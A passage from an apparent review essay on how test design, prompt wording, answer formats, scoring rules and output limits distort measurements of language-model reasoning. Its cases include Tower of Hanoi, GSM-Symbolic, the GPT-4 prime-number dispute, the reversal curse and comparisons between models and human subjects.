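The formula fits some of Apple's results. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which implies about 3% with nine disks, and its accuracy did collapse at nine. But Claude's accuracy fell more steeply than the formula predicts. Claude solved somewhat under 80% of the seven-disk puzzles and almost none with eight disks, while the formula predicts 64% at eight disks for a model that solves 80% at seven.

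The position of the first error is also hard to explain with a constant error rate per move. If the rate were constant, adding disks would give a model more chances to make a mistake late in the puzzle but would not make the first 50 moves any harder. Yet in Apple's data, the first error sometimes came earlier on larger puzzles. With eight disks, it typically came around move 50. At that error rate, a model would solve only about 17% of the seven-disk puzzles, far fewer than Claude did. The error rate per move therefore seems to rise with the size of the puzzle.

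### Giving the model the plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

Most of the models that Sinha and colleagues tested were almost perfect on the first step, but their totals soon went wrong. Qwen3-32B, the best in this part of the study, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without written reasoning. Errors in execution alone can therefore cause a collapse. This doesn't prove that they caused the collapse Apple reported, but Sinha and colleagues point out that the models Apple tested followed the correct plan for many moves before they failed.

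The researchers also found that the error rate changes during a task. To find out why, they edited the record of the model's earlier answers. Even when that record contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. The more errors the researchers inserted, the further accuracy fell. Larger models were just as vulnerable to these errors, but reasoning models were not. The effect of earlier errors cannot explain why Apple's reasoning models made their first error earlier on larger puzzles, since it begins only after a model has made a mistake.

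Under the simple model, a system with accuracy *p* per step has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. That gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement that barely shows on a short test can make a long task possible. When Sinha and colleagues put many steps into a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

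Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tried a similar approach on Tower of Hanoi itself. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle, and shuffled the disks' labels so that the models could not repeat a memorized solution. The prompt explained how to choose the disk for move *n* by writing *n* in binary and finding the last 1, whose position from the right gives the disk to move. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew, even though the models did not have to discover a solution.

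Raju and Netrapalli report that a constant, independent error rate fits their data badly. They propose that small inaccuracies build up in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. Once the total error passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. In their formula, the largest error in an answer has *q* independent parts, each drawn from a bell curve whose width is proportional to *c*. The answer is right if the sum of the squared parts stays below the threshold.

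This produces a curve that stays near 100% for short tasks and then drops more steeply than *p*^*T*. If *q* is 2, a model that solves 80% of 127-move puzzles should solve about 33% of 255-move puzzles. That is closer to Claude's results than the 64% from the simple formula, but still well above zero.

Across eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, the new formula fitted most of the results, including those for multiplication and another task from Dziri and colleagues. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt made the model follow one fixed method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been switching methods as the numbers got longer.

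A formula with two adjustable parameters can fit many falling curves, so these fits are only modest evidence for the mechanism. Changing the prompt gives better evidence. When Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash tag each digit with its place in the number, it became more accurate at long multiplication than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. Evidently, Flash could already produce the right method for multiplying, and its errors had come from losing track of the digits.

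### A million moves without an error

If slips are the main obstacle, catching them should allow much longer solutions. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a team at the technology company Cognizant tested this on Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call handled a single move. For every move, the team collected answers until one led by a set number of votes, discarding responses that showed signs of error. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

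Voting helps so much because it makes a wrong move far less likely. If each answer is right 99% of the time, the answers are independent, and all the wrong ones agree with each other (the worst case), the wrong move wins the vote with a probability of about (0.01/0.99)^*k*. This is about one in a million when *k* is 3 and one in 100 million when *k* is 4. The chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves without an error is effectively zero without voting, about 34% when *k* is 3, and 99% when *k* is 4.

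The result shows that models can carry out a very long procedure when something corrects their errors. It provides little evidence about planning, because the researchers decided how to divide the task. Dividing the task may not be enough on its own. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also split Tower of Hanoi into short stages, but without voting, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at around eight disks.

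### Failures that remain

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had models play Tower of Hanoi one move at a time in a simulator that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one. The models should have been able to recover from any mistake, because a player can reach the goal from any legal position. Yet the performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once.

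The models got stuck in loops. With eight disks, when they returned to an earlier position, they repeated a previous sequence of moves about 40% of the time, even though the prompt included their full history. The *p*^*T* model cannot explain this, because in that model a single mistake ends the attempt. Repeating unhelpful moves looks more like a failure to plan.

The evidence is limited, though, because Su and colleagues ran each test once and did not try the reasoning versions of the two models in the simulator. Their conclusion that apparent reasoning is largely "high-probability mode following" is much broader than results from two models on one puzzle can support.

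Other studies have found sharp drops across many more models. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) ruled out two of the artifacts from the Apple dispute by choosing problems whose solutions fit within each model's output limit and using solver programs to confirm that solutions existed. Most open-source models still did well on Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks and failed with six or more. On a 127-move puzzle, reasoning models first went wrong at move 89 and ordinary models at move 23, so written reasoning seems to delay the first error but not prevent it.

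*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, without tools, on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems at all six levels, while most of the other models began failing at the third. Average performance across all the models fell most between the third and fourth levels.

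The *p*^*T* formula predicts an abrupt drop in Tower of Hanoi accuracy even if the error rate per move never changes. Utsho and colleagues use this formula, but they also treat abrupt drops as a sign that models rely on brittle shortcuts, and expect genuine reasoning to decline gradually. They place the "collapse threshold" where accuracy falls fastest, and any falling curve has such a point.

Their results also mix different kinds of failure. They count an answer as a collapse if it is incomplete or if the grader cannot read it, so some collapses may be problems of length or format. In Sudoku, almost every model failed at every level, including the easiest. Zhu and colleagues advise checking for a faulty test when models keep failing an easy task.

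### A circuit puzzle with and without code

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) compared the same models with and without the ability to run code. The puzzle uses a hidden circuit of many small rules. Each rule checks three of 12 input bits and fires if all three are 1 and a separate bit has switched the rule on. The circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of rules fire.

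The model sees the first *g* rules and 32 input-output examples, and has to identify the next rule. It must calculate what the known rules contribute to each example, cancel that out, and find the three bits that explain what is left. Raising *g* adds calculation, but the number of possible answers stays at 220.

| Model | Known rules | Correct without tools | Correct with code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
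| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 127 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 255 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of GPT-5.6 Sol's six failures with code were server errors. Both models could write programs that solved the puzzle, so they could find a suitable procedure, but they could not carry it out reliably in their own text.

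The simple error model explains part of the drop. If the work grows in proportion to the number of known rules, a score of 3% with 127 rules implies about 66% with 15. Claude Opus 4.8 got close to that, at 60%. GPT-5.6 Sol got all ten right, so its score probably fell more steeply than a constant error rate would produce.

Koplow and colleagues also used two smaller Qwen3 models to check whether writing a program helps if the model cannot run it. After a model had solved one step with code, they left the program and its output in the prompt, switched off code execution and asked for the next step. Accuracy stayed below 1%, even when the model could revise its answer three times.

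### Whether tools change what a test measures

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) argue in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that Apple's experiments exposed an "agentic gap", meaning that the models could reason but had no means of acting on their reasoning. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed River Crossing with five pairs and a three-person boat, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible." With Python, both o4-mini and the older GPT-4o solved that River Crossing puzzle.

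Khan and colleagues then tried the puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty plan and gave an invalid answer. The first plan from o4-mini was also faulty, but the model tested it in code, saw that it failed and switched to one that worked. Khan and colleagues give these as examples without reporting success rates, and a boat for four makes the puzzle easy. They also blame the output limit for the collapse Apple reported, but that explanation is wrong near eight disks.

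Their argument for tools does not depend on that mistake. Someone who needs a thousand correct moves would normally write a program, and a test that forbids this measures how well a model can work through every move itself. Many AI systems can now run code, so a score obtained without it may be a poor guide to how they perform in use.

Tools may do the work that the researcher wants to measure. On the smaller River Crossing puzzles, o4-mini and GPT-4o typically used breadth-first search, in which the computer tries every sequence of crossings, shortest first, until one works. The models turned the rules into code, but the computer did both the planning and the execution.

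Tools can also hide differences between models. In the tests by Srivastava and colleagues, GPT-5 averaged 66.8% without tools and the much smaller GPT-5-nano averaged 38.1%, but with tools they scored 83.6% and 82.0%. But using tools takes some skill. The small model Qwen2.5-3B used them successfully 41.2% of the time, compared with 94.2% for GPT-5.

Results without tools are the right evidence for a claim about what a model can work out in its own text, and they matter for long tasks that no program can take over. But they cannot show that a system able to run code would fail. On the circuit puzzle, for example, the same model can score 3% without an interpreter and 100% with one.

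### PlanBench and later models

Tower of Hanoi has a well-known procedure, so it is a weak test of planning. PlanBench, a benchmark from Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues, requires a model to find its own sequence of actions for tasks such as rearranging blocks or delivering packages. Some versions replace the usual names with unrelated words, which makes it harder for the model to rely on familiar examples.

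*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa et al., 2025) credits a series of influential studies with establishing that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning tasks. That was a fair description of the models at the time, and GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks in the paper's comparison.

Later models did much better. Corrêa and colleagues wrote new problems based on the latest International Planning Competition, a contest for planning software, and checked every plan with a validation program. GPT-5 performed about as well as leading planning programs. Disguising the names in the problems lowered the models' scores, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was still competitive with the strongest programs.

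Retests on PlanBench itself support the same conclusion, though less consistently. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) covers four sets of PlanBench problems, including disguised ones. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on its own, up from 74.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than in a system built around PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems. With that system, it solved every problem in three sets and more than 90% in the fourth.

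The prompt can affect planning scores as much as the choice of model does. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025), GPT-6 Sol scored close to zero on one set of Blocks World problems with a plain prompt, and adding a worked example did not help. Its scores were almost perfect when the prompt used PDDL or had the model keep track of the blocks' positions. On another set of Blocks World problems, it got perfect scores with all four prompts.

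## Experiments that change the wording, the answer format or the scoring rule

Rerunning the same questions with one other thing changed, as in the Blocks World tests of GPT-6 Sol, is the most direct way to find out whether a failure comes from the model or from the test. Sometimes researchers can skip the rerun and score the model's old answers under a new rule.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

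In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen and James Zou of Stanford and Matei Zaharia of Berkeley reported that the June version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was much worse at some tasks than the March version. One test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written also fell, from 52% to 10%. Many users already suspected OpenAI of weakening the model to save computing time, and they took the study as confirmation, although the researchers had not suggested this.

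All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and reported the results in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of these numbers prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. Neither version could tell primes from composites, and only the answer they usually gave had changed. In one answer, the March version listed every prime it needed to try as a divisor of 19,997, then said that none of them divided it, without doing any of the divisions.

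In the code test, Chen and colleagues sent each answer unedited to LeetCode, a website that runs solutions to programming exercises. The June version usually put its program between two sets of three backquotes, which make a chat window display the text as code. LeetCode treated the backquotes as part of the program, so the program failed.

Chen and colleagues later revised the paper, adding composite numbers to the first test and scoring the code again after removing everything that wasn't code.

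| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Primes and composites | 84% | 51% |
| Code run as written | 52% | 10% |
| Code run after removing other text | 52% | 70% |

With the marks removed, the June version of GPT-4 solved 35 of the 50 exercises, compared with 26 for the March version. The June version still had not followed an instruction to write only code, which matters to a company whose software runs the model's answers automatically. But the test provides no evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

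The corrected result for primes, a fall from 84% to 51%, looks like a real loss but is harder to interpret because some of the new composites were very easy. The paper's examples include 16,450 and 9,175, which anyone can rule out as primes from the last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30 to prevent such shortcuts. About two-thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. If Chen and colleagues picked composites at random from that range and used equal numbers of composites and primes, a model that checked only the last digit and otherwise answered "prime" would score about 84%, while one that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

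One clear change in the June version was that it often ignored the instruction to think step by step. Another test asked how many "happy" numbers lie in a given range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the March version's accuracy from 27.0% to 83.6%, but the June version's only from 32.0% to 35.2%. The average answer shrank from over 2,000 characters in March to 10 in June. Without the request for reasoning, the June version was slightly more accurate than the March version, so the loss came from how it responded to that request. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) drew a similar conclusion about the whole dispute in a talk that October, saying they had found no evidence of lost capability but that eliciting it now took slightly different prompts.

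The revision also introduced a new artifact. To measure how well GPT-4 followed instructions, Chen and colleagues asked it to answer yes or no in square brackets. The score fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June, mainly because the June version wrote "[Yes]" with a capital letter.

These versions of GPT-4 are now far behind the best models, many of which can run a short program to check whether a number is prime.

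### School arithmetic with new names and numbers

Changing the questions slightly can show whether a model has memorized them. GSM8K is a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and its questions may have leaked into training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test, then tested 25 models on these versions.

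Scores varied from version to version. Changing only the names had a small effect, and changing the numbers had a larger one. Most models also scored higher on the original questions than on the typical new version. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models could not reason logically and were instead imitating solutions from their training data.

Desi Ivanova and colleagues reanalyzed these results in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* and found that much of the variation could be chance. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right. Its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so scores from 72% to 88% would be unsurprising. In the experiment, Llama3-8B's scores ranged from about 69% to 81% and GPT-4o's from about 91% to 98%, and both ranges are consistent with chance.

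Ivanova and colleagues then tested whether each model did worse on the new questions than on the originals. Three models did significantly worse, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. At the usual 5% threshold, 25 such tests would produce about one significant result by chance even if there were no real differences. But 100 original questions are too few to reveal a drop of a few points, so the 21 models may have done slightly worse on the new ones. When the team pooled the largest model from each of seven families, the overall drop was barely significant (*p* = 0.047). With the smallest model from each family, it was not quite significant (*p* = 0.078).

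Some of the decline may also have come from harder arithmetic. In the one template that the paper printed in full, the original question involved 62 toys, but the new versions used between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models made mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths, and used this to predict the models' accuracy on the template. They predicted that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three calculations right from 86.6% to 82.1%. This 4.5-point drop is close to the 5.9 points the model lost across the whole test. For Llama3-8B, the predicted drop was only 0.8 points.

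This estimate relies on a single template, and Mirzadeh and colleagues say their numbers stayed within the range where models calculate accurately. Phi-3.5-mini's drop was also small enough to be due to chance, so it may not need an explanation. Giving the models a calculator would help separate arithmetic mistakes from reasoning mistakes.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the questions longer, which lowered accuracy and made scores more variable. They saw both effects as signs of pattern-matching. But a longer question usually requires more calculations, and small errors add up, as they do in Tower of Hanoi. Most of the extra variability follows from the lower accuracy, because scores vary most by chance when a model gets half the questions right.

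Results in English may understate the problem in other languages. MGSM-Pro, a dataset described on Mila's page for the researcher Kosei Uemura, applies the same method in nine languages. Changing the digits caused large drops in performance in many of the languages with little training data.

### The irrelevant sentence

Another GSM-Symbolic test added irrelevant details to questions. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

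This failure remained after the reanalysis. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model, including o1-preview, one of the strongest in the study, did significantly worse with the extra sentence than on the original questions. Phi-3-mini had the largest drop, over 65%. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question that lacked the extra sentence usually didn't help.

The reason the models failed is less clear. School problems rarely include useless details, so a model may have learned to treat every number as relevant. Ivanova and colleagues proposed warning the models that some information might be irrelevant. If the warning restored the scores, that would suggest the models could ignore the sentence all along but had difficulty detecting that they should.

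The 2024 percentages are a poor guide to current models, so a claim that irrelevant details confuse today's models needs a new test. People still commonly cite the original paper, according to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), whose author had seen no follow-up explicitly showing that newer models had overcome these failures.

### A deficit that depended on the answer format

Repeating an experiment many times does not remove an artifact that affects every repetition. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained existing models to reason in Greek and checked whether they had lost other abilities. All 12 trained models they compared scored lower on commonsense questions than before training, with a deficit of 3.0 percentage points. If training had no effect and each result were a coin flip, all 12 would score lower only once in 4,096 tries.

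Kirouane and Petrocheilos then asked 300 of the same questions again, telling the models to reply with only the letter of the answer. The deficit became a gain of 1.7 points, and they withdrew their claim that training had damaged the models' common sense. The gain is about five questions out of 300, so it is weak evidence of an improvement. The rerun does show that the deficit depended on having the models write out their reasoning.

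On logic questions with three options, the letter-only format lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. These questions apparently required written reasoning, which the format prevented. The same format can therefore remove an artifact from one test and introduce one in another.

The same project had an even larger error in its scoring. The prompt asked for the answer on a separate line, but the scoring program searched the whole response and used the last option mentioned. If a model gave the right answer and then explained why another option was wrong, the program could record that other option. This produced a false advantage of 29.8 points for the trained model, which wrote shorter answers. The program also misread Greek numbers, which use a period to separate thousands, and treated 114.200 as a little over 114. That mistake affected only five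 of 1,100 answers, but tests written in English would not have revealed it.

### When the scoring rule causes the collapse

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) describe a scoring failure in their own software. They gave five small models 500 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. The models averaged about 80% with ordinary prompts, but 14% when the prompt asked them to reason step by step.

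A score well below the 25% expected from guessing is a warning sign. The scoring software marked an answer correct only if the response, or its last line, began with the correct letter. Responses that included reasoning typically began with words such as "Looking" or "First" and gave the letter in the middle of a sentence.

Karmakar and Chatterjee tried two ways to correct the scoring. Searching the same responses for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised the average to 75.5%. Adding the word "Answer" to the end of each response and having the model write one more letter raised it to 80.8%. These were gains of 61 to 67 points. The first method gives cleaner evidence because the second gave models whose responses had been cut short another chance to answer.

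The wording of a prompt can also cause a real drop in performance. In the same study, Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction away from the text that the model had to classify. On two benchmarks of short texts, accuracy fell for all five models, by 6 to 47 points. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic fell from 74.7% to 27.6%. The change had little effect on the two reasoning benchmarks. These were small models with at most about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the figures may not apply to larger ones. Still, two research groups could report very different scores for the same model without either making an obvious mistake.

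### Output limits that matter and limits that don't

An output limit can also cause false failures, but the number of responses it cuts short is a poor measure of how many. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) studied routing, which means sending each question to the cheapest model that can answer it. They gave four Gemma 4 models a limit of 256 tokens on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The limit cut off 65% of the responses, but only 5% to 12% of all responses, depending on the model, had no readable answer, so most of the truncated ones already included an answer letter.

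How the team scored these responses made a bigger difference. They first used another AI model as a judge, which gave full marks to 58.3% of the largest model's responses. A program that compared the chosen letters with the answer key scored the model at 82.1%, or about 78% if unreadable responses count as wrong. The judge had often marked down correct answers with incomplete explanations. On medical questions, the judge's scores were too high: it gave the largest model 88.8%, while comparing letters with the answer key gave 83.3%.

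Garg and Sagtani conclude that scoring problems inflate the number of questions that no model can solve, but their evidence for the size of this effect on MMLU is weak. They compare 20.5% under judge scoring with about 17.9% under letter scoring. The first figure is the share of questions that all four models missed, while the second is the error rate of the largest model alone. The share that all four missed under letter scoring could be considerably lower than 17.9%.

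A better way to measure the effect of an output limit is to change the limit and ask the same questions again. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, did this with three Qwen models and 150 ARC-Challenge questions, giving 450 pairs of responses. Cutting the limit from 8,192 tokens to 2,048 did not reduce accuracy. Every response still contained an answer, and two changed from wrong to right, probably by chance.

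The 2,048-token limit did matter on harder mathematics problems. The Qwen models hit it before giving a final answer in 49 of 450 responses, and two DeepSeek models did so in 5 of 300. When Yang and Hou raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, all five DeepSeek responses reached an answer, but only three were right. A model that hits the limit would therefore not necessarily have answered correctly with more tokens.

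Yang and Hou also found that rechecking can introduce its own bias. At first, the DeepSeek models trailed the Qwen models by 7.9 points in mathematics. After a panel of AI judges reviewed answers that the scoring program might have wrongly rejected, DeepSeek led by 6.9 points. But the panel had reviewed 93% of DeepSeek's rejected responses and only 31% of Qwen's, partly because the team had not kept the full text of Qwen's responses. DeepSeek's lead may therefore reflect the uneven review. A fair correction has to apply the same checks to every model compared.

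### A failure that held up: the reversal curse

Some failures persist when researchers change the wording and the format. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that require "B is A." They trained GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Models that learned a fact with the name first could not supply the name when given the description.

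Berglund and colleagues checked the probability that a model assigned to the correct name, and found it no higher than for a random name. As in Gwern's parity experiment, the probabilities are stronger evidence than a list of wrong answers, because a model can output a wrong name even when it gives the correct one a raised probability. Larger models did no better, and neither rephrasing the facts nor adding other examples in both orders solved the problem.

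GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could usually name the actor Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it usually failed when asked who her son was. This evidence is less conclusive than the experiments with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order of the names appeared in GPT-4's training data.

One objection is that the model's failure to write the name might result more from how OpenAI's training service worked than from a limitation of language models. The service split each training example into a prompt and a completion, and the model learned mainly to produce the completion. If the name was always in the prompt, the model had little practice in writing it.

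The format cannot be the whole explanation. Berglund and colleagues also found the effect in Llama models, which they trained without OpenAI's service, and when they wrote the facts as questions and answers. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on complete biographies of invented people, so the models learned to predict the names as well as everything else. These models still could not identify a person from the details unless the training data included facts in the reverse order.

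Models can usually infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the prompt itself contains the fact. They have difficulty when they must answer the reversed question by recalling a fact they learned in training. Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* that the answer format also matters. Models trained on facts with the name first could often pick the right name from a list, even though they could not produce it unaided. The multiple-choice format did not help in this way when the description came first in training.

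Changing the training can remove much of the effect. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva et al., 2024) reports that models became much better at reversed questions when trained on text in both the usual and the reverse order, with names kept intact. In a 2025 study of how models generalize, Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind also improved results by having a model write out what follows from its training facts, including the reversals, and adding these statements to the training data. The original finding therefore holds for models that learn a fact in one order through standard training, but it does not show a permanent limit on what language models can learn.

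## Comparisons between models and human subjects

A claim that models lack an ability people have rests on measurements of both, and either measurement can be distorted by how the test was run. For a fair comparison, researchers have to give both groups the same instructions, practice and way of responding, and score them by the same rule. Several well-known studies violated at least one of these conditions.

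In a 2020 article, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to comparisons of people and machines. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarizes his argument that people and machines often take a test in different ways, so a gap in their scores may not reflect a gap in what they can do.

Even an identical test can be harder for one group because of its auxiliary demands, which are the things it requires besides the ability being measured. One group may meet these demands easily while the other fails because of them. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) measured four abilities in 13 models, using a more demanding and a less demanding method for each. For grammar, the more demanding method was to ask the model which of two sentences was more correct. The less demanding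 method was to compare the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, which did not require it to understand a question about grammar. For three of the four abilities, the more demanding method lowered the performance of small models significantly more than that of large ones.

Guessing may explain part of this difference. On the reasoning tests, the easier method let models choose from a list of answers, and random guessing gets some of those right but almost none when the model has to write the answer itself. The grammar result avoids this problem because guessing scores 50% with either method, but it was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046).

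In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that evaluators overlook demands that people meet without effort. Test conditions that suit people then look neutral, and a model that fails under them appears to lack the ability being tested. They also describe a double standard in which researchers readily suspect that a model passed a test without having the ability, but seldom suspect that it failed despite having it.

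A model can make mistakes on a task even after learning a general procedure for it. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments on small networks that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The networks developed a general procedure, but answers they had memorized earlier continued to interfere with it, so they still made mistakes on new problems.

### Nested sentences

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red," the verb "holds" has to agree with "man," although the nouns on either side of "man" are plural. Many linguists think the ability to nest one clause inside another is central to human language.

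In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested whether four sizes of GPT-2 could match verbs to their nouns in nested constructions. They checked whether each model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. The models almost never got the inner verb wrong when it came directly after its noun. When a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinets" separated the two, and the inner noun was singular while the other two nouns were plural, accuracy on the inner verb fell below the 50% expected from guessing. The plural nouns were apparently misleading the models.

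In an earlier study led by Lakretz, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), people scored above chance on such sentences, although that study used Italian and the GPT-2 tests used English.

In 2023, Andrew Lampinen found a larger mismatch in a follow-up study by the same group. According to Millière and Rathkopf, people had received instructions, training and feedback before the test, while the models had seen the sentences with no introduction. Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt to make up for this. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those people were tested on.

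The examples may have taught the models the pattern instead of revealing that they already knew it, but the training could also have taught it to the people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that people may also need some experience with the task before they do well on the hardest sentences. GPT-2's scores without examples are still valid, but they no longer show a difference between people and transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

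Lakretz and colleagues used sentence probabilities, the method that Hu and Frank consider less demanding. A test can therefore remove one auxiliary demand and still contain another.

### Judging whether a sentence is grammatical

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct, repeating each question ten times. Half the sentences were ungrammatical. The models were right 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. They answered yes 75% of the time, and none beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. The researchers also tested 80 people, who did much better on the ungrammatical sentences and changed their answers less often.

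A model's tendency to answer yes can hide some knowledge of grammar. When asked whether sentences were grammatical, text-davinci-003 answered yes 89.1% of the time and was right 55.6% of the time. These figures imply that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones. It could tell them apart a little, but its accuracy mostly reflected its tendency to answer yes.

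*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) removed the effect of this habit by pairing each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, then checking which the models gave the higher probability. The models were right almost every time on seven of the eight constructions. The exception was center embedding, the kind of nesting that Lakretz and colleagues had studied, on which people also scored slightly below chance, at 47.1%.

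Hu and colleagues then repeated the original yes-or-no test under conditions closer to those people had been given. In the first study, people had pressed one key for "correct" and another for "not correct," while the models wrote free answers that the researchers had to interpret. In the repeat, four models received the same text that people had seen, including the instruction to choose between two letters. Three of the four no longer tended to accept sentences as correct. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored people, but text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two of the three models in the original study, remained close to chance.

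The answer key was also open to dispute. In the original data, 43% of participants accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work," which the key marked as ungrammatical.

In *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024), the original team objected that the pairs had replaced a judgment about one sentence with a comparison between two. The objection is reasonable, because people had judged each sentence alone. But it does not apply to the test in which the models received the same instructions as people and also judged one sentence at a time.

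The two teams still disagree about what counts as knowing grammar. Hu and colleagues point out that people can speak correctly without being able to explain the rules, so a model that fails to answer questions about grammar may still know it. Dentella and colleagues reply that if fluent writing counts as evidence that a model knows grammar, poor judgments should count as evidence that it does not.

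Newer models have narrowed the dispute. In *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024), GPT-4 scored 80.3% on the same task and people scored 76.1%, but GPT-4 changed its answers on ungrammatical sentences more often. The temperature setting could explain part of that difference, since randomness makes a model switch between answers with similar probabilities.

### Whether people could look back

Mismatched conditions can also make people look better than they are. In 2024, a team that included Dentella and Gary Marcus reported that models understood short statements less well than people, who got 90% of the questions right. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues suspected that the people had reread the statements after seeing the questions. For *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), they gave the same items to 120 new participants. Those who saw the statement and question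 together scored 85%, while those who could not look back scored 73%.

The lower figure put people behind Falcon-180B-Chat, at 76%, and GPT-4, at 81%. A model from OpenAI's newer o1 series got every item right.

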